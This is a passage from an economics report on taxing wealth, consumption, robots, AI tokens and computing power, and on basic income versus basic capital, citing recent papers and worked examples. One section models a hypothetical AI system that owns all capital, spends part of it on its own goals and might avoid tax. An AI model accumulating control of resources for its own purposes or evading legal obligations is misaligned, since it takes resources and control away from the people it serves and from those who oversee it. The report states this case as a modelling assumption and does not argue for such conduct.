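No government would want to tax near these maximums, since a 77% tax on all wages would do great harm for the last few dollars it raised. The formula also somewhat overstates the maximums, because it holds the capital stock fixed. If investors reduced capital in proportion to the fall in work, the most the government could raise at a capital share of 40% would be 40% of output instead of 46%.

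Switching to consumption taxes would not require extraordinary rates at first. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States could raise all its current revenue with a 31% tax on personal income or a 37.5% tax on consumption. Many countries already collect a good deal of revenue through value-added tax, a sales tax that exempts what businesses buy from each other. Income taxes that exempt retirement savings also work much like consumption taxes.

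### An economy without labour

Korinek and Lockwood then look at an AK economy, where labour isn't needed and people differ only in how much capital they started with. A consumption tax no longer discourages work, because nobody works. If the government shares the revenue equally, it can bring people's consumption as close to equal as it likes. For example, if one family would have spent $1 million a year and another has no income, a high enough tax would bring each family's consumption close to $500,000, assuming their total consumption stays the same.

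| Consumption tax | Richer family consumes | Family without income consumes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| 100% | $750,000 | $250,000 |
| 900% | $550,000 | $450,000 |

In theory, the richer family would still invest as much as before, because the tax takes the same fraction of its spending every year. But a 900% tax would lead to an enormous black market. People would also make more things at home and buy more of whatever the government had trouble taxing.

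Governments could reduce some of these problems by taxing goods at different rates, though most economists now think this is hardly worth the trouble. A uniform tax makes a dishwasher more expensive but leaves the time spent washing up by hand untaxed. Higher taxes on goods used in time-consuming activities would partly correct for this. The harm from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so such corrections would matter much more at high rates than at today's.

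Korinek and Lockwood conclude that governments should tax the normal return to capital after all if these problems limit how high the consumption tax can go. Under the square rule, raising a capital income tax from 0% to 1% does about one-fortieth of the harm of raising it from 20% to 21%, but redistributes about as much money. Some tax on capital is therefore worth having whenever wealth is unequal and the consumption tax has reached that limit. Korinek and Lockwood don't estimate the best rate, which depends on how strongly saving responds to the tax.

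This considerably narrows the disagreement with Straub and Werning. Both papers find a role for capital taxes when a government can't rely on consumption taxes to reach existing wealth.

### Rents and land

Taxing rents is even more attractive in theory because it doesn't discourage investment. A government could take most of the furniture maker's $120,000 of rent and the workshop would stay open, whereas taxing the $130,000 normal return would discourage investment in new workshops.

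A cash-flow tax is one way to separate the normal return on an investment from rent. Firms deduct the whole cost of an investment immediately but can't deduct interest. Suppose a firm invests $1 million, needs a 9% return, and faces a 50% tax. The deduction saves it $500,000, so its owners put in only $500,000. If the investment brings in $1.09 million a year later, the owners keep $545,000, which is still a 9% return. If it brings in $1.2 million, the extra $110,000 is rent, and the government gets half of it.

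A tax on economic rent has to treat losses the same way as gains, which means paying firms when investments fail. Governments rarely do this in full. High profits can also be a reward for taking risks. Someone who backs ten AI companies and loses everything on nine needs a very large profit on the tenth. A tax that took most of that profit and gave nothing back for the failures would discourage the investment, even though the profit looked like rent.

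Korinek and Lockwood expect identifying rents to become more worthwhile as the capital share grows. Besides land, their examples include radio spectrum, satellite orbits, deposits of rare earths and unique datasets. They warn that some of these only appear to be fixed in supply. For example, a heavy tax on rare earth deposits could discourage people from looking for more. If a government can't tell rents from normal returns and has to tax both at the same rate, the presence of rents still justifies a higher rate.

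A tax on land and other natural resources may not raise enough. Trammell and Patel estimate their share of income at about 5%, and a tax can't take more than that, because nobody would want to own land that cost more in tax than it earned. Even a 100% tax would fall slightly short of the 5.3% of GDP that Tabarrok's scenario with 10% growth requires. Including urban land raises the figure, but much of its value comes from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel think governments could tax less of it if businesses became able to move anywhere. It is also hard to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system.

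Monopoly profits could be a much larger source of revenue. By one estimate, pure profit is 18% of American GDP, though such estimates depend heavily on the assumed normal return. If AI companies gained lasting market power, a well-designed tax on rents might raise more from them than from all the world's land, until land became scarce.

### When AI systems reinvest most output

A consumption tax raises little if people consume only a small part of what the economy produces. Raising revenue equal to 25% of output takes a 37.5% tax when consumption is two-thirds of output, but a 250% tax when it is a tenth. Korinek and Lockwood think consumption could become a small share of output if a few owners of AI companies were already so rich that they reinvested nearly everything, or if AI systems controlled the capital and used it for their own purposes.

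They model the extreme case, in which an AI system owns all capital and people live entirely on the tax it pays. The system spends part of its resources on its own goals and reinvests the rest. Its capital then grows according to

$$K_{t+1} = (1-\tau)\,\gamma A K_t$$

where $A$ is output per unit of capital, including the capital that is left at the end of the year, $\gamma$ is the fraction that the AI system doesn't spend on its own goals, and $\tau$ is the tax rate. People receive $\tau\gamma A K_t$. Korinek and Lockwood compare the choice of tax rate to harvesting a growing tree. Taking more now leaves a smaller tree to harvest later.

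In the simple case, the best tax rate is $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight people put on next year's well-being relative to this year's. With $\beta$ at 0.96, the rate is 4%. This rate doesn't depend on how productive the AI system is. Faster growth makes waiting pay off more, but it also makes people richer later, which gives them less reason to wait, and the two effects cancel out.

They don't cancel if people are less willing to shift consumption from one year to another. The general formula is

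$$\tau^* = 1-\beta^{\nu}(\gamma A)^{\nu-1}$$

where $\nu$ measures that willingness and equals 1 in the simple case. With $\nu$ at 0.5 and capital that would grow by 20% a year without the tax, the best rate is 10.6%, or about 11%. The table shows what the two rates would mean if the AI system started with $1 trillion.

| | 4% tax | 10.6% tax |
|---|---|---|
| People receive in the first year | $48 billion | $127 billion |
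| Annual growth of AI capital | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| People receive after 30 years | $3.3 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

People receive more under the 4% tax than under the 10.6% tax from about the 14th year onwards. Both taxes are heavier than their rates suggest, because they apply to the whole capital stock plus its return, like an annual wealth tax. In the first year, the 4% tax takes 24% of the growth in capital, and the 10.6% tax takes 63%.

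Straub and Werning's formula for a tax on capitalists is also $1-\beta$ in the comparable case, where the two reactions to future taxes exactly offset each other. In both situations, people who can't save for themselves have to let someone else's capital grow and regularly take part of it, and it makes little difference to the formula whether the owner is a capitalist or an AI system.

Korinek and Lockwood assume that an AI system controlling the whole economy would obey the law and wouldn't change its spending habits to avoid the tax, so their formula doesn't address whether it would actually pay. Their result is more useful in two less extreme cases. If human owners reinvested nearly everything, a government could collect the tax through something like today's corporate tax, without the deductions that now protect much of the normal return. If a non-profit organisation ran the AI systems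 for everyone's benefit, it could follow the same rule without any tax by paying out 4% of its resources each year and reinvesting the rest.

The stages also matter for proposals to tax AI directly. Taxes on AI services that households buy work like consumption taxes, while taxes on robots and computing power work like capital taxes.

### Should taxes also spread ownership?

A consumption tax can collect the same amount from families with very different incomes. Suppose one family has $1 million a year in capital income and reinvests 90% of it, while another earns $100,000 in wages and spends it all. Each spends $100,000 including tax, so a 25% consumption tax collects $20,000 from each. A 4% tax on capital income would raise the same total, $40,000, entirely from the first family.

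Supporters of consumption taxes can reply that the first family will pay when it spends the money, and will pay more because the money has grown. Until then, the money doesn't raise the family's living standards. This is a good answer if the aim is to equalise living standards, but it doesn't address concentrated power, because the family still decides what its companies do and can use its wealth for political influence.

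Preventing ownership from becoming more concentrated could slow economic growth. In the earlier example, two families both earn 20% a year on their wealth, but one reinvests 90% of its income and the other 50%, so the ratio of their wealth grows 8.2-fold in 30 years. A flat consumption tax doesn't change this if they keep reinvesting the same fractions. An annual tax of about 9% on the first family's wealth would keep the ratio constant by cutting the growth of that wealth from 18% a year to 10%. If that family owned most of the economy's capital, economic growth would slow by nearly as much, unless the people who received the revenue invested it.

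Trammell and Patel accept this cost, but argue that taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones should discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive. People tend to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own future spending, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum part of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. This would stop the keenest savers from getting ever richer relative to everyone else, but it works like a 100% tax on saving beyond what the rule allows.

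Growiec and colleagues also prefer capital taxes. They calculate that a consumption tax whose revenue is shared equally reduces income inequality, but by less than a tax on capital, because capital income is more concentrated. Their calculation assumes that everyone spends the same fraction of their income. If the rich spend a smaller fraction, the advantage of capital taxes is even larger. The two papers disagree mainly because this calculation leaves out any effect of the tax on investment, which is the main reason Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption.

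According to Growiec and colleagues, the economists Spencer Bastani and Daniel Waldenström argue that a rising capital share makes taxes on capital more important relative to taxes on labour, even if automation stays limited. They add that it may be best to tax the kinds of capital that raise the pay of high earners. Both suggestions would narrow the gap between tax rates that strains European budgets in Bastani and colleagues' model.

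### Taxing wealth or the income from it

A tax on wealth and a tax on capital income are equivalent only when everyone earns the same return. If that return is 5%, a 1% wealth tax takes as much as a 20% tax on the income from that wealth.

Suppose two owners have $1 million each, and one earns 25% on it while the other earns 5%. A 20% tax on capital income takes $50,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second. A 3% wealth tax raises the same total but takes $30,000 from each. The wealth tax leaves more capital with the owner who earns the higher return, and pressures the other to find a better use for the money or sell. The economist Fatih Guvenen and co-authors have argued for wealth taxes for this reason.

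The same feature makes a flat wealth tax worse at limiting inequality. If both owners reinvested everything for 30 years, the first would end up 73 times as rich as the second under the income tax, and 215 times as rich under the wealth tax. To offset this, the wealth tax would have to rise steeply with wealth, which would remove some of its advantage for productive owners.

The argument also relies on high returns coming from good management. Trammell and Patel expect investing talent to stop mattering once AI systems make the investment decisions. If they are right, there is less to gain from leaving capital with whoever earns the highest return.

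### Can governments promise not to tax wealth again?

The best tax rate on capital depends on when a government sets it. Before anyone has saved, the best rate is zero, according to Atkinson and Stiglitz. The economist Stanley Fischer pointed out in 1980 that after people have saved, a government that wants to redistribute would choose a rate of 100%, because a tax can't discourage saving that has already happened. Real governments are in what Hemel calls the "middle of history", when there is already a lot of unequal wealth to tax but people are also deciding how much to save for the future.

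A one-time levy would solve the problem if people believed the government's promise never to repeat it. Japan imposed such a levy in 1946 and 1947, with a top rate of 90%. Tax theorists usually assume that governments can't make the promise convincing except in unusual circumstances like those of post-war Japan. In 1999 Donald Trump, then a businessman considering a run for president, proposed a single 14.25% levy on the richest Americans to pay off the federal debt, but it was never adopted.

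Consumption taxes have a milder version of the same problem. Raising the rate from 25% to 50% reduces what $100 of savings can buy from $80 to $67, which takes a sixth of the value of existing wealth. Korinek and Lockwood reject an open levy on wealth as impractical, partly because people might expect another one. They acknowledge that an unexpected rise in the consumption tax is a hidden levy. Raising today's rates to very high levels would probably take several increases, and savers who saw the first would expect more and have a reason to spend before the next one.

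A constitutional limit might help, but Hemel notes that later governments can reinterpret or ignore it. Building the offices and records needed to tax wealth can also make savers more nervous, because a government with those offices and records can seize wealth more easily.

Hemel argues that low taxes on capital can also worry savers. If they allow inequality to grow, political pressure for a large seizure may grow too, and savers may start to expect one. A moderate tax that most voters accepted could then encourage more investment than a very low tax that nobody expected to last.

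## Do taxes on robots, compute and AI use work?

Taxes on automation can slow it and protect some people's wages, but in most models the best rates are low and the taxes raise little money. The effects depend on what the government taxes. The table gives an example of each of the four main options.

| The government taxes | Example | What the tax discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a robot | The furniture maker pays an extra 5% on a $100,000 sanding robot | Replacing carpenters, but also buying robots that would help them |
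| Owning computing hardware | A data-centre company pays 2% a year on the value of its chips | Building data centres |
| Using AI | A customer pays an extra 10% on the bill from an AI company | Using AI, or at least paying an outside company for it |
| The profits of firms that automate | The furniture maker pays 25% of its profit | Reporting profits in that country, and investing there if the tax also takes part of the normal return |

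### Robot taxes

Economists usually advise against taxing the machines that firms use. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government shouldn't use taxes to influence firms' choice of inputs if its other taxes are good enough. A tax on inputs makes the economy produce less, and the government could do better by leaving inputs untaxed and redistributing the larger output. The case for a robot tax is that the other taxes aren't good enough. An income tax depends on what people earn, not on their occupation, so it can't single out the workers who compete with robots. Making robots more expensive raises those workers' pay directly.

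In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles conclude that a robot tax should be temporary. In their model, robots replace people in routine jobs and make everyone else more productive. Young people choose which kind of work to train for, but older routine workers can no longer switch. A robot tax helps these older workers, but it also encourages young people to train for jobs that are disappearing. The best tax therefore starts above zero and falls to zero as the older routine workers retire. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, half of them will have retired after 20 years.

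Phasing out the tax makes sense only if young people can train for work that machines won't take over, and AI may leave no such work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka argue in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, and that this could happen soon.

Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023) shows that it is uncertain whether governments should tax or subsidise robots. Routine workers tend to earn less than professionals but more than manual workers such as cleaners, so raising routine pay narrows the gap with professionals and widens the gap with manual workers. According to *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), Thuemmel finds that governments should subsidise robots while automation is new, and tax them once they are cheaper and inequality is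 greater.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2023) used estimates of how robots have affected American wages at different pay levels to calculate that the best tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They also found that the best rate may fall as automation continues, even if inequality rises, because the rate depends on how much one more robot would change wages rather than on how unequal wages already are.

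These taxes would raise almost no revenue. If firms spent 1% of GDP on robots each year, a 3.7% tax would raise less than 0.04% of GDP. Tabarrok's scenario with 10% growth requires a transfer of 5.3%.

Robots are also hard to define. A self-checkout machine replaces cashiers but doesn't look like a robot, while a robot arm in a new factory may replace nobody. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that some scholars doubt governments could define or administer such a tax. South Korea's policy, often described as the world's first robot tax, only reduced an existing tax credit for investment in automation, which avoided the problem of inventing a new tax.

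### Does the American tax code favour machines?

A government could also slow automation by removing tax advantages machines already have. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated the effective American tax rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the early 2010s, and the 2017 tax reform cut it to about 5%.

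Suppose a worker would do a job for $35,000 a year after tax, and a machine that does the same job costs $40,000 a year before tax. With a 30% tax on labour, the firm has to pay $50,000 for the worker. If taxes add only $2,000 to the cost of the machine, the firm chooses the machine, although the worker would have cost less without taxes.

The example holds only if the displaced worker stops working. If another employer would pay the worker $50,000, automating the job was the right decision, because it freed the worker to produce more elsewhere. The case for correcting the tax code is therefore stronger when displaced workers have trouble finding jobs.

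Acemoglu and co-authors calculate that setting general tax rates on labour and capital at their best levels would raise employment by about 4% and labour's share of income by 0.8 percentage points. They prefer this reform to a special tax on automation, which is useful in their model only if the government can't make the reform. The reform would tax capital more, so the usual concerns about discouraging investment apply.

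### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a different reason to tax automation. Workers are also customers, so when a firm replaces them with AI, their spending falls. The firm keeps everything it saves on wages, but its competitors bear most of the lost sales. Each firm therefore automates more than it would if all of them decided together, which leaves both workers and owners worse off.

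In the model, an industry has $N$ identical firms, each with the same number of jobs. If firm $i$ automates a fraction $\alpha_i$ of its jobs, its profit per original job is

$$\pi_i = \pi_0 + s\alpha_i - \ell\bar{\alpha} - \frac{k}{2}\alpha_i^2$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the profit without any automation, $s$ is the saving from replacing one worker, and $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average automation rate in the industry. The constant $k$ measures how quickly jobs become harder to automate. The industry's lost sales per displaced worker are

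$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$$

where $w$ is the wage, $\eta$ is the fraction of lost pay that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of their income that workers spend on the industry's products.

A firm that automates one more job itself loses only $\ell/N$ in sales, so it stops automating when $s - \ell/N = k\alpha_i$. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss, $\ell$, and stop when $s - \ell = k\alpha$.

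Suppose there are ten firms, the wage is $50,000 and AI can do a worker's job for $15,000, so $s$ is $35,000. Displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so $\ell$ is $17,500. These proportions come from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration. If $k$ is $50,000, the results are as follows.

| | Jobs automated | Change in profit per original job | Workers' income per original job |
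|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | – | $50,000 |
| Firms decide together | 35% | +$3,060 | $37,750 |
| Each firm decides alone | 66.5% | +$580 | $26,725 |

A proportional tax on profits doesn't change this outcome. If the government takes a fraction $t$ of profit, the firm keeps $(1-t)\pi_i$ and stops automating when

$$(1-t)\left(s - \frac{\ell}{N} - k\alpha_i\right) = 0$$

Dividing both sides by $1-t$ removes the tax. The level of automation that gives the highest profit before tax also gives the highest profit after tax. A charge of $\tau$ for each automated job is different, because it reduces the saving from automating:

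$$s - \tau - \frac{\ell}{N} = k\alpha_i$$

A charge of $\tau = \ell(1 - 1/N)$, equal to the lost sales that fall on competitors, makes each firm act as if all the firms had decided together. In the example, the charge is $15,750 per job and reduces automation from 66.5% to 35%.

Other policies do less in this model. A universal basic income supports people's spending but doesn't change the saving from automating one more job. An agreement between five of the ten firms would lower their automation only to 52.5%, and each would gain by breaking it. Even if firms had to give workers all their profits, automation would fall only to 63.6%. Insurance against lost wages and successful retraining work better because they raise $\eta$, which reduces the lost sales.

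The result for profit taxes holds only if firms can deduct every cost of automating. If they couldn't deduct the cost of fitting AI into their business, for example, a 20% profit tax would reduce automation from 66.5% to 53%. Real profit taxes can therefore slow automation, or speed it up if the deductions are generous enough. They are also easier to avoid, because multinational companies can report profits in low-tax countries. Anthropic has published a proposal to limit this by dividing a company's taxable profits between places according to where its customers are.

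### Would the lost spending really matter?

The assumptions about spending are the weakest part of the Layoff Trap argument. In the basic model, an automated industry makes and sells as much as before, and lower spending only reduces the price. The lower price hurts the firms but helps everyone who still has money to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up incomes in money terms, so their total leaves out this gain to buyers. They acknowledge the problem when they discuss AI that also raises output.

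In a downturn, firms often cut production instead of prices, which causes a real loss. But central banks can respond by lowering interest rates, and governments by spending more. The argument is strongest if layoffs come too fast for either response to keep up.

The assumption that workers spend half of their income on one industry's products is also extreme. If they spent 2%, the industry would lose $700 in sales per displaced worker instead of $17,500, and firms deciding alone would automate only 1.3 percentage points more than firms deciding together. Most of the lost spending would then hurt other industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say this makes the full problem larger than in their model, but a tax designed around one industry would miss most of it.

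The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If owners spent half their profits on them, firms deciding alone would still automate 63.6% of jobs, so the assumption makes less difference than one might expect.

Whether firms automate too much or too little depends on what happens to displaced workers. If they found better-paid jobs, automation would increase spending, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

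Their model predicts mass layoffs together with falling profits, mainly in industries with many competing firms. A monopolist wouldn't automate too much, because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself. They accept that displacement hasn't yet reached the scale needed to test this, and they call the problem a vulnerability, not a crisis that has already begun. American profits have been high in recent years, so there is little sign of the trap so far.

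The economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi make another case for slowing automation, one that doesn't depend on lost sales. They argue that firms automate too quickly when displaced workers can't borrow enough to get by until they find new work.

### Taxing the use of AI

AI companies often charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of one. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing these charges. With a 10% tax, a company that charges $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country, so countries without AI companies of their own would also receive revenue.

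A token tax requires someone to check how many tokens the AI company sold. Irwin and colleagues would give this job to the cloud companies whose computers run the models. If they couldn't verify the number, the AI company would pay a standard amount based on typical use of that model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's workings. The first two methods don't yet work reliably, partly because many models produce reasoning that customers never see. A firm that runs a free model on its own computers isn't billed for tokens, and finding such firms would require governments to track advanced chips.

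Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, want to tax only final consumers. A household would pay the tax on its AI assistant, but a company would pay nothing on a chatbot it uses for business. Korinek and Lockwood argue, as they do for robots, that taxing business use would push firms towards less productive methods and discourage investment in AI. Governments could collect the tax through existing value-added or sales taxes.

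The exemption weakens one of Irwin and colleagues' main arguments, that AI has a tax advantage over human workers. A company that replaced 100 customer-service agents with AI would pay neither token tax on the AI nor payroll tax for the agents. The exemption also means the tax would raise little revenue. If households spent 1% of their budgets on AI services and consumption was two-thirds of GDP, a 10% tax would raise about 0.07% of GDP.

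Korinek and Lockwood allow one exception, based on work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. If it is costly to redistribute income afterwards, a tax on technologies that replace workers can encourage firms to develop ones that help workers instead. The tax stops being useful once labour has lost most of its value, because no available technology would then raise wages much.

Growiec and colleagues expect token taxes to become less effective over time. In the short run, a token tax that pays for equal transfers could reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, because ownership of AI companies is so concentrated. But in their model, software's share of income shrinks towards zero as chips and robots become the bottleneck. If that share fell from 50% to 1%, a 10% tax on software income would raise 0.1% of total income instead of 5%.

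That calculation applies only to a tax on software owners' income. A real token bill also pays for chips, buildings and electricity. If chips became the bottleneck, much of the bill would go to chip owners, and a tax on the whole bill would lose less of its revenue than the model suggests. Companies could still avoid the tax by changing how they charge, for example by offering a free chatbot funded by advertising, which has no token bill.

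### Taxing computing hardware

A tax on computing hardware would be harder to avoid in this way, because large data centres are easy to find. It would also apply to the chips that Growiec and colleagues expect to earn a growing share of income, which is why they prefer taxes on computing power and robots to taxes on tokens.

A tax on compute makes computing more expensive. In Albrecht's example, a data centre has to earn 33% of its value each year. A 2% annual tax on its value would raise that to 35%, making computing about 6% more expensive in the long run. If all data centres were worth 10% of GDP, the tax would raise 0.2% of GDP. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid this kind of tax until AI systems themselves use much of what the economy produces. A tax on chip makers' monopoly profits doesn't have the same drawback, because those profits are rent.

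Governments could instead tax the amount of calculation a model performs. Irwin and colleagues object that if a company finds a way to write the same text with half the calculation, it pays half the tax, although the text replaces just as much human work. They say a token tax would stay the same. But the token tax they propose is a percentage of the price, so it would also halve if the new method halved the price. A fixed charge per token would avoid this, but it would become a larger share of the price as AI got cheaper.

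Governments could also tax electricity, because they can measure its use with existing meters. Growiec and colleagues note that an electricity tax would encourage companies to make AI more energy-efficient. That would be good for the environment, but it would also reduce the revenue from the tax.

### Permits for robots and computing power

Governments could also limit the number of machines directly. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published by Thomas Larsen and colleagues in 2026, recommends that countries agree to cap their production of robots and computing hardware. Companies would have to buy a permit before they build. The government would auction these permits, allow owners to trade them, and use the revenue to pay an equal "Citizen's Dividend".

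With a tax, the government sets the price of automation and firms choose the quantity, while with a permit system, the government sets the quantity and firms' bids determine the price. Suppose a tax of $50,000 per robot would lead firms to buy 10 million robots a year. Selling 10 million permits a year would have the same effect, because firms would bid the permit price up to $50,000. Then robots improve, and each becomes worth $30,000 more to its buyer.

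| After robots improve | Robots bought | Price of tax or permit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $50,000 per robot | 16 million | $50,000 | $800 billion |
| 10 million permits | 10 million | $80,000 | $800 billion |

The table assumes that firms buy 2 million more robots for every $10,000 fall in the cost of a robot. The tax and the permits raise the same revenue in this example, but the tax allows 6 million more robots. Permits are therefore better for a government that mainly wants to slow the change, and a tax is better for one that wants to avoid blocking very useful machines. *AI 2040* mainly aims to slow the change, to allow more time to make AI safe.

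In the scenario, the United States has a cap of 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit costs about $200,000. If 20 million of those robots already existed, permits for the other 60 million would raise $12 trillion, or about $35,000 per American. These figures depend on an economy that grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox. If the economy grew more slowly, permits would be worth much less.

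Growiec and colleagues treat the plan as equivalent to a tax on robots and computing hardware that pays for a universal basic income. They think it would be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because companies pay before they build and the plan confines AI-run industry to special zones that governments monitor closely. The plan would still need a definition of a robot.

Permits leave a few people owning the machines. A cap would even help those who bought robots before it took effect, since scarcity would make their robots more valuable. If the government gave permits to existing companies instead of selling them, the companies would also keep the $800 billion in the example, and there would be no dividend to pay.

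## Do people gain more from cash payments or from shares of capital?

A universal basic income (UBI) gives everyone regular cash, and universal basic capital (UBC) gives everyone a share of what capital earns. In any one year, the two can give people the same income. For example, if the public owns 40% of all capital and divides the earnings equally, people receive the same amount as they would if private owners held all capital and paid a 40% tax on its income, with the revenue shared equally. But the policies can lead to very different incomes in later years, and they put different people in control of companies.

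### What a basic income does in a model

In the simplest version, everyone receives a payment $b$ and pays tax at rate $t$ on their other income, $y$. If average income is $\bar{y}$, disposable income is

$$(1-t)y + b, \qquad b = t\bar{y}$$

If the average income is $60,000, a 20% income tax funds a payment of $12,000 to each person. Someone with no other income ends up with $12,000, someone with $30,000 ends up with $36,000, and someone with $150,000 ends up with $132,000.

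Fuller models include how people respond to the payment and the tax. Some people work less because the payment makes them richer and the tax reduces what they earn from another hour of work. A guaranteed income also gives people less reason to save for emergencies. It can help students pay for college, but a higher tax on wages makes a degree less valuable. If these responses cut average income to $54,000, the tax has to rise to 22.2% to pay for the same $12,000, and the higher tax may reduce income further.

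### Why later generations could lose more

*Universal Basic Income* (Daruich and Fernández, 2024) follows these responses across generations in a model of the American economy. Parents in the model invest in their children's skills and give them money when they grow up. Wages are uncertain, and people can only partly insure themselves against losing them. Every adult then starts to receive $1,000 a month in 2020 dollars, funded by a higher tax on wages. The figures below come from the manuscript, Daruich and Fernández (2022).

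The payments cost 18% of GDP at first. The average tax on an extra dollar of wages rises by 29 percentage points immediately and by another six over time. In the long run, hours worked fall by 17% for people with a college education and by 23% for everyone else. The capital stock shrinks by 27% and GDP by 20%. Inequality in after-tax income falls by about half on the paper's measure, but most people are worse off. The average loss is equivalent to 6% of consumption for current adults and 22% for people born in the long run.

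Current adults lose less because most already have their education, and the economy still has most of its old capital during their lifetimes. Later generations start with fewer skills, less money from their parents and fewer machines to work with. Daruich and Fernández tested this explanation by holding skills and capital fixed.

| Version of the model | Current adults | People born in the long run |
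|---|---|---|
| Full model | −6.0% | −22.3% |
| Children's skills don't respond | −5.9% | −12.6% |
| Capital stock and interest rate don't respond | +2.4% | −4.2% |
| Neither responds | +2.7% | −0.8% |

The averages combine very different results for different groups. Among current adults, the least skilled quarter gain 1.7% even in the full model, while the most skilled quarter lose 13.2%.

The effects of a UBI also depend on which tax pays for it. When a consumption tax does, every generation gains on average. Daruich and Fernández attribute this gain to relying less on wage taxes, and find that it would be larger without the UBI. But they also cite two studies of similarly large payments, also funded by consumption taxes, that found long-run gains but left out the links between parents and children. The economist Gustavo Ventura, whom Blei quotes, concludes from recent research that UBI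 is "generically a bad idea". That seems too strong, given how much depends on the tax and on parents' behaviour.

Most of the losses also depend on wages remaining a substantial share of income. If machines did nearly all the work, there would be too little wage income to tax to fund a UBI, and output would fall only slightly when people worked less or skipped college. The fall in saving would still reduce output, perhaps by more than it does now, because growth would depend on accumulating capital. In the model, the smaller capital stock accounts for about half of the fall in GDP.

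Daruich and Fernández also tested a version in which workers lose their jobs more often. The UBI then harmed current adults less and later generations more. However, this version represents automation only as a higher risk of being out of work and leaves out the extra output that machines would produce. They say they did not design the model to study automation. The model is better evidence about introducing a large UBI today than about having one after full automation.

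### Trials of cash payments

A recent German trial found that cash payments had almost no effect on employment. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who didn't. All were between 21 and 40, lived alone and were not unemployed at the start. Social security records showed the same employment rate in both groups, with a margin of error of five percentage points.

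Recipients reported working about 1.3 hours less a week. About 3% moved to part-time jobs, and a similar percentage started training or education. Income tax and social insurance payments fell by about €90 a month per recipient, so each €1,000 of basic income would cost the government about €1,075. This estimate is imprecise because there were so few recipients, and the true loss of revenue could be zero.

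Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues report in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (2025) that the payments improved recipients' mental health and life satisfaction. WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026) reports that about 80% of the gains in well-being and freedom of choice remained more than a year after the payments ended.

Other trials and programmes have had similarly small effects on work. Bernhard and colleagues cite a recent American trial in which labour market participation fell by 3.9 percentage points and recipients worked one or two hours less a week. A Finnish experiment found no effect on employment. Alaska's yearly payments to residents also left employment unchanged, but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

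These results are compatible with the losses Daruich and Fernández find, because the trials leave out most of what causes those losses. Private donors funded the German trial, so recipients didn't face higher taxes, and its 107 recipients were too few to change the country's wages or capital stock. In Daruich and Fernández's closest equivalent to the trials, one generation receives the payment for life and no one is taxed to fund it. Its members work 9.6% fewer hours, invest more in their children's skills and are much better off. When the same generation has to pay the tax, hours fall by 17.1% and its members lose on average. The trials are good evidence that modest payments don't make people give up work, but they can't test a permanent, tax-funded programme.

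### Should payments require work?

Korinek and Juelfs (2022) argue in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that payments should not require work, especially as machines become more productive. In their model, a government that wants to maximise total well-being phases out work as machine income grows. It starts with people who produce little and dislike their jobs, because they give up the least by stopping. A work requirement would instead keep the least productive people working.

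Korinek and Juelfs don't treat it as a loss of efficiency when someone quits because of a UBI, because that person thought the job worth doing only because they needed the money. If many people work less, employers also have to offer higher wages or better conditions. Economists would still count the tax that pays for the UBI as a cost.

Korinek and Juelfs accept two possible reasons to encourage work. A job may benefit other people, for example through friendships and political stability, or it may benefit the worker in ways that the worker underestimates. Losing a job often harms people's health and families, but retirement makes people happier on average, so the harm seems to come partly from social expectations. Korinek and Juelfs would support jobs during the transition for people who want them, and expect society to find better sources of structure and company in the long run. Their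 case is weaker if work provides something that clubs, families and volunteering can't replace, and the experience of retirees can't settle whether it does for 25-year-olds. A job guarantee is a compromise that offers work to people who want it. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) discusses a pilot of such a guarantee in Marienthal, Austria.

For now, Korinek and Juelfs prefer benefits for people with low incomes, because $1,000 a month for every American would have used almost all federal revenue in 2022. If most people lost their wages, there would be less reason to exclude anyone. They suggest starting with a small universal basic income that grows in line with the part of national income that doesn't go to labour.

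Suppose national income is 100, labour receives 60, and the UBI is 5% of the 40 in non-labour income, which is 2. If the economy doubles and labour's share drops to 30%, non-labour income reaches 140 and the UBI rises to 7. The rule works less well if AI replaces workers without creating much growth. If national income stays at 100 and labour's share falls to 45%, wages drop by 15 but the UBI rises by only 0.75.

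### Forms of universal basic capital

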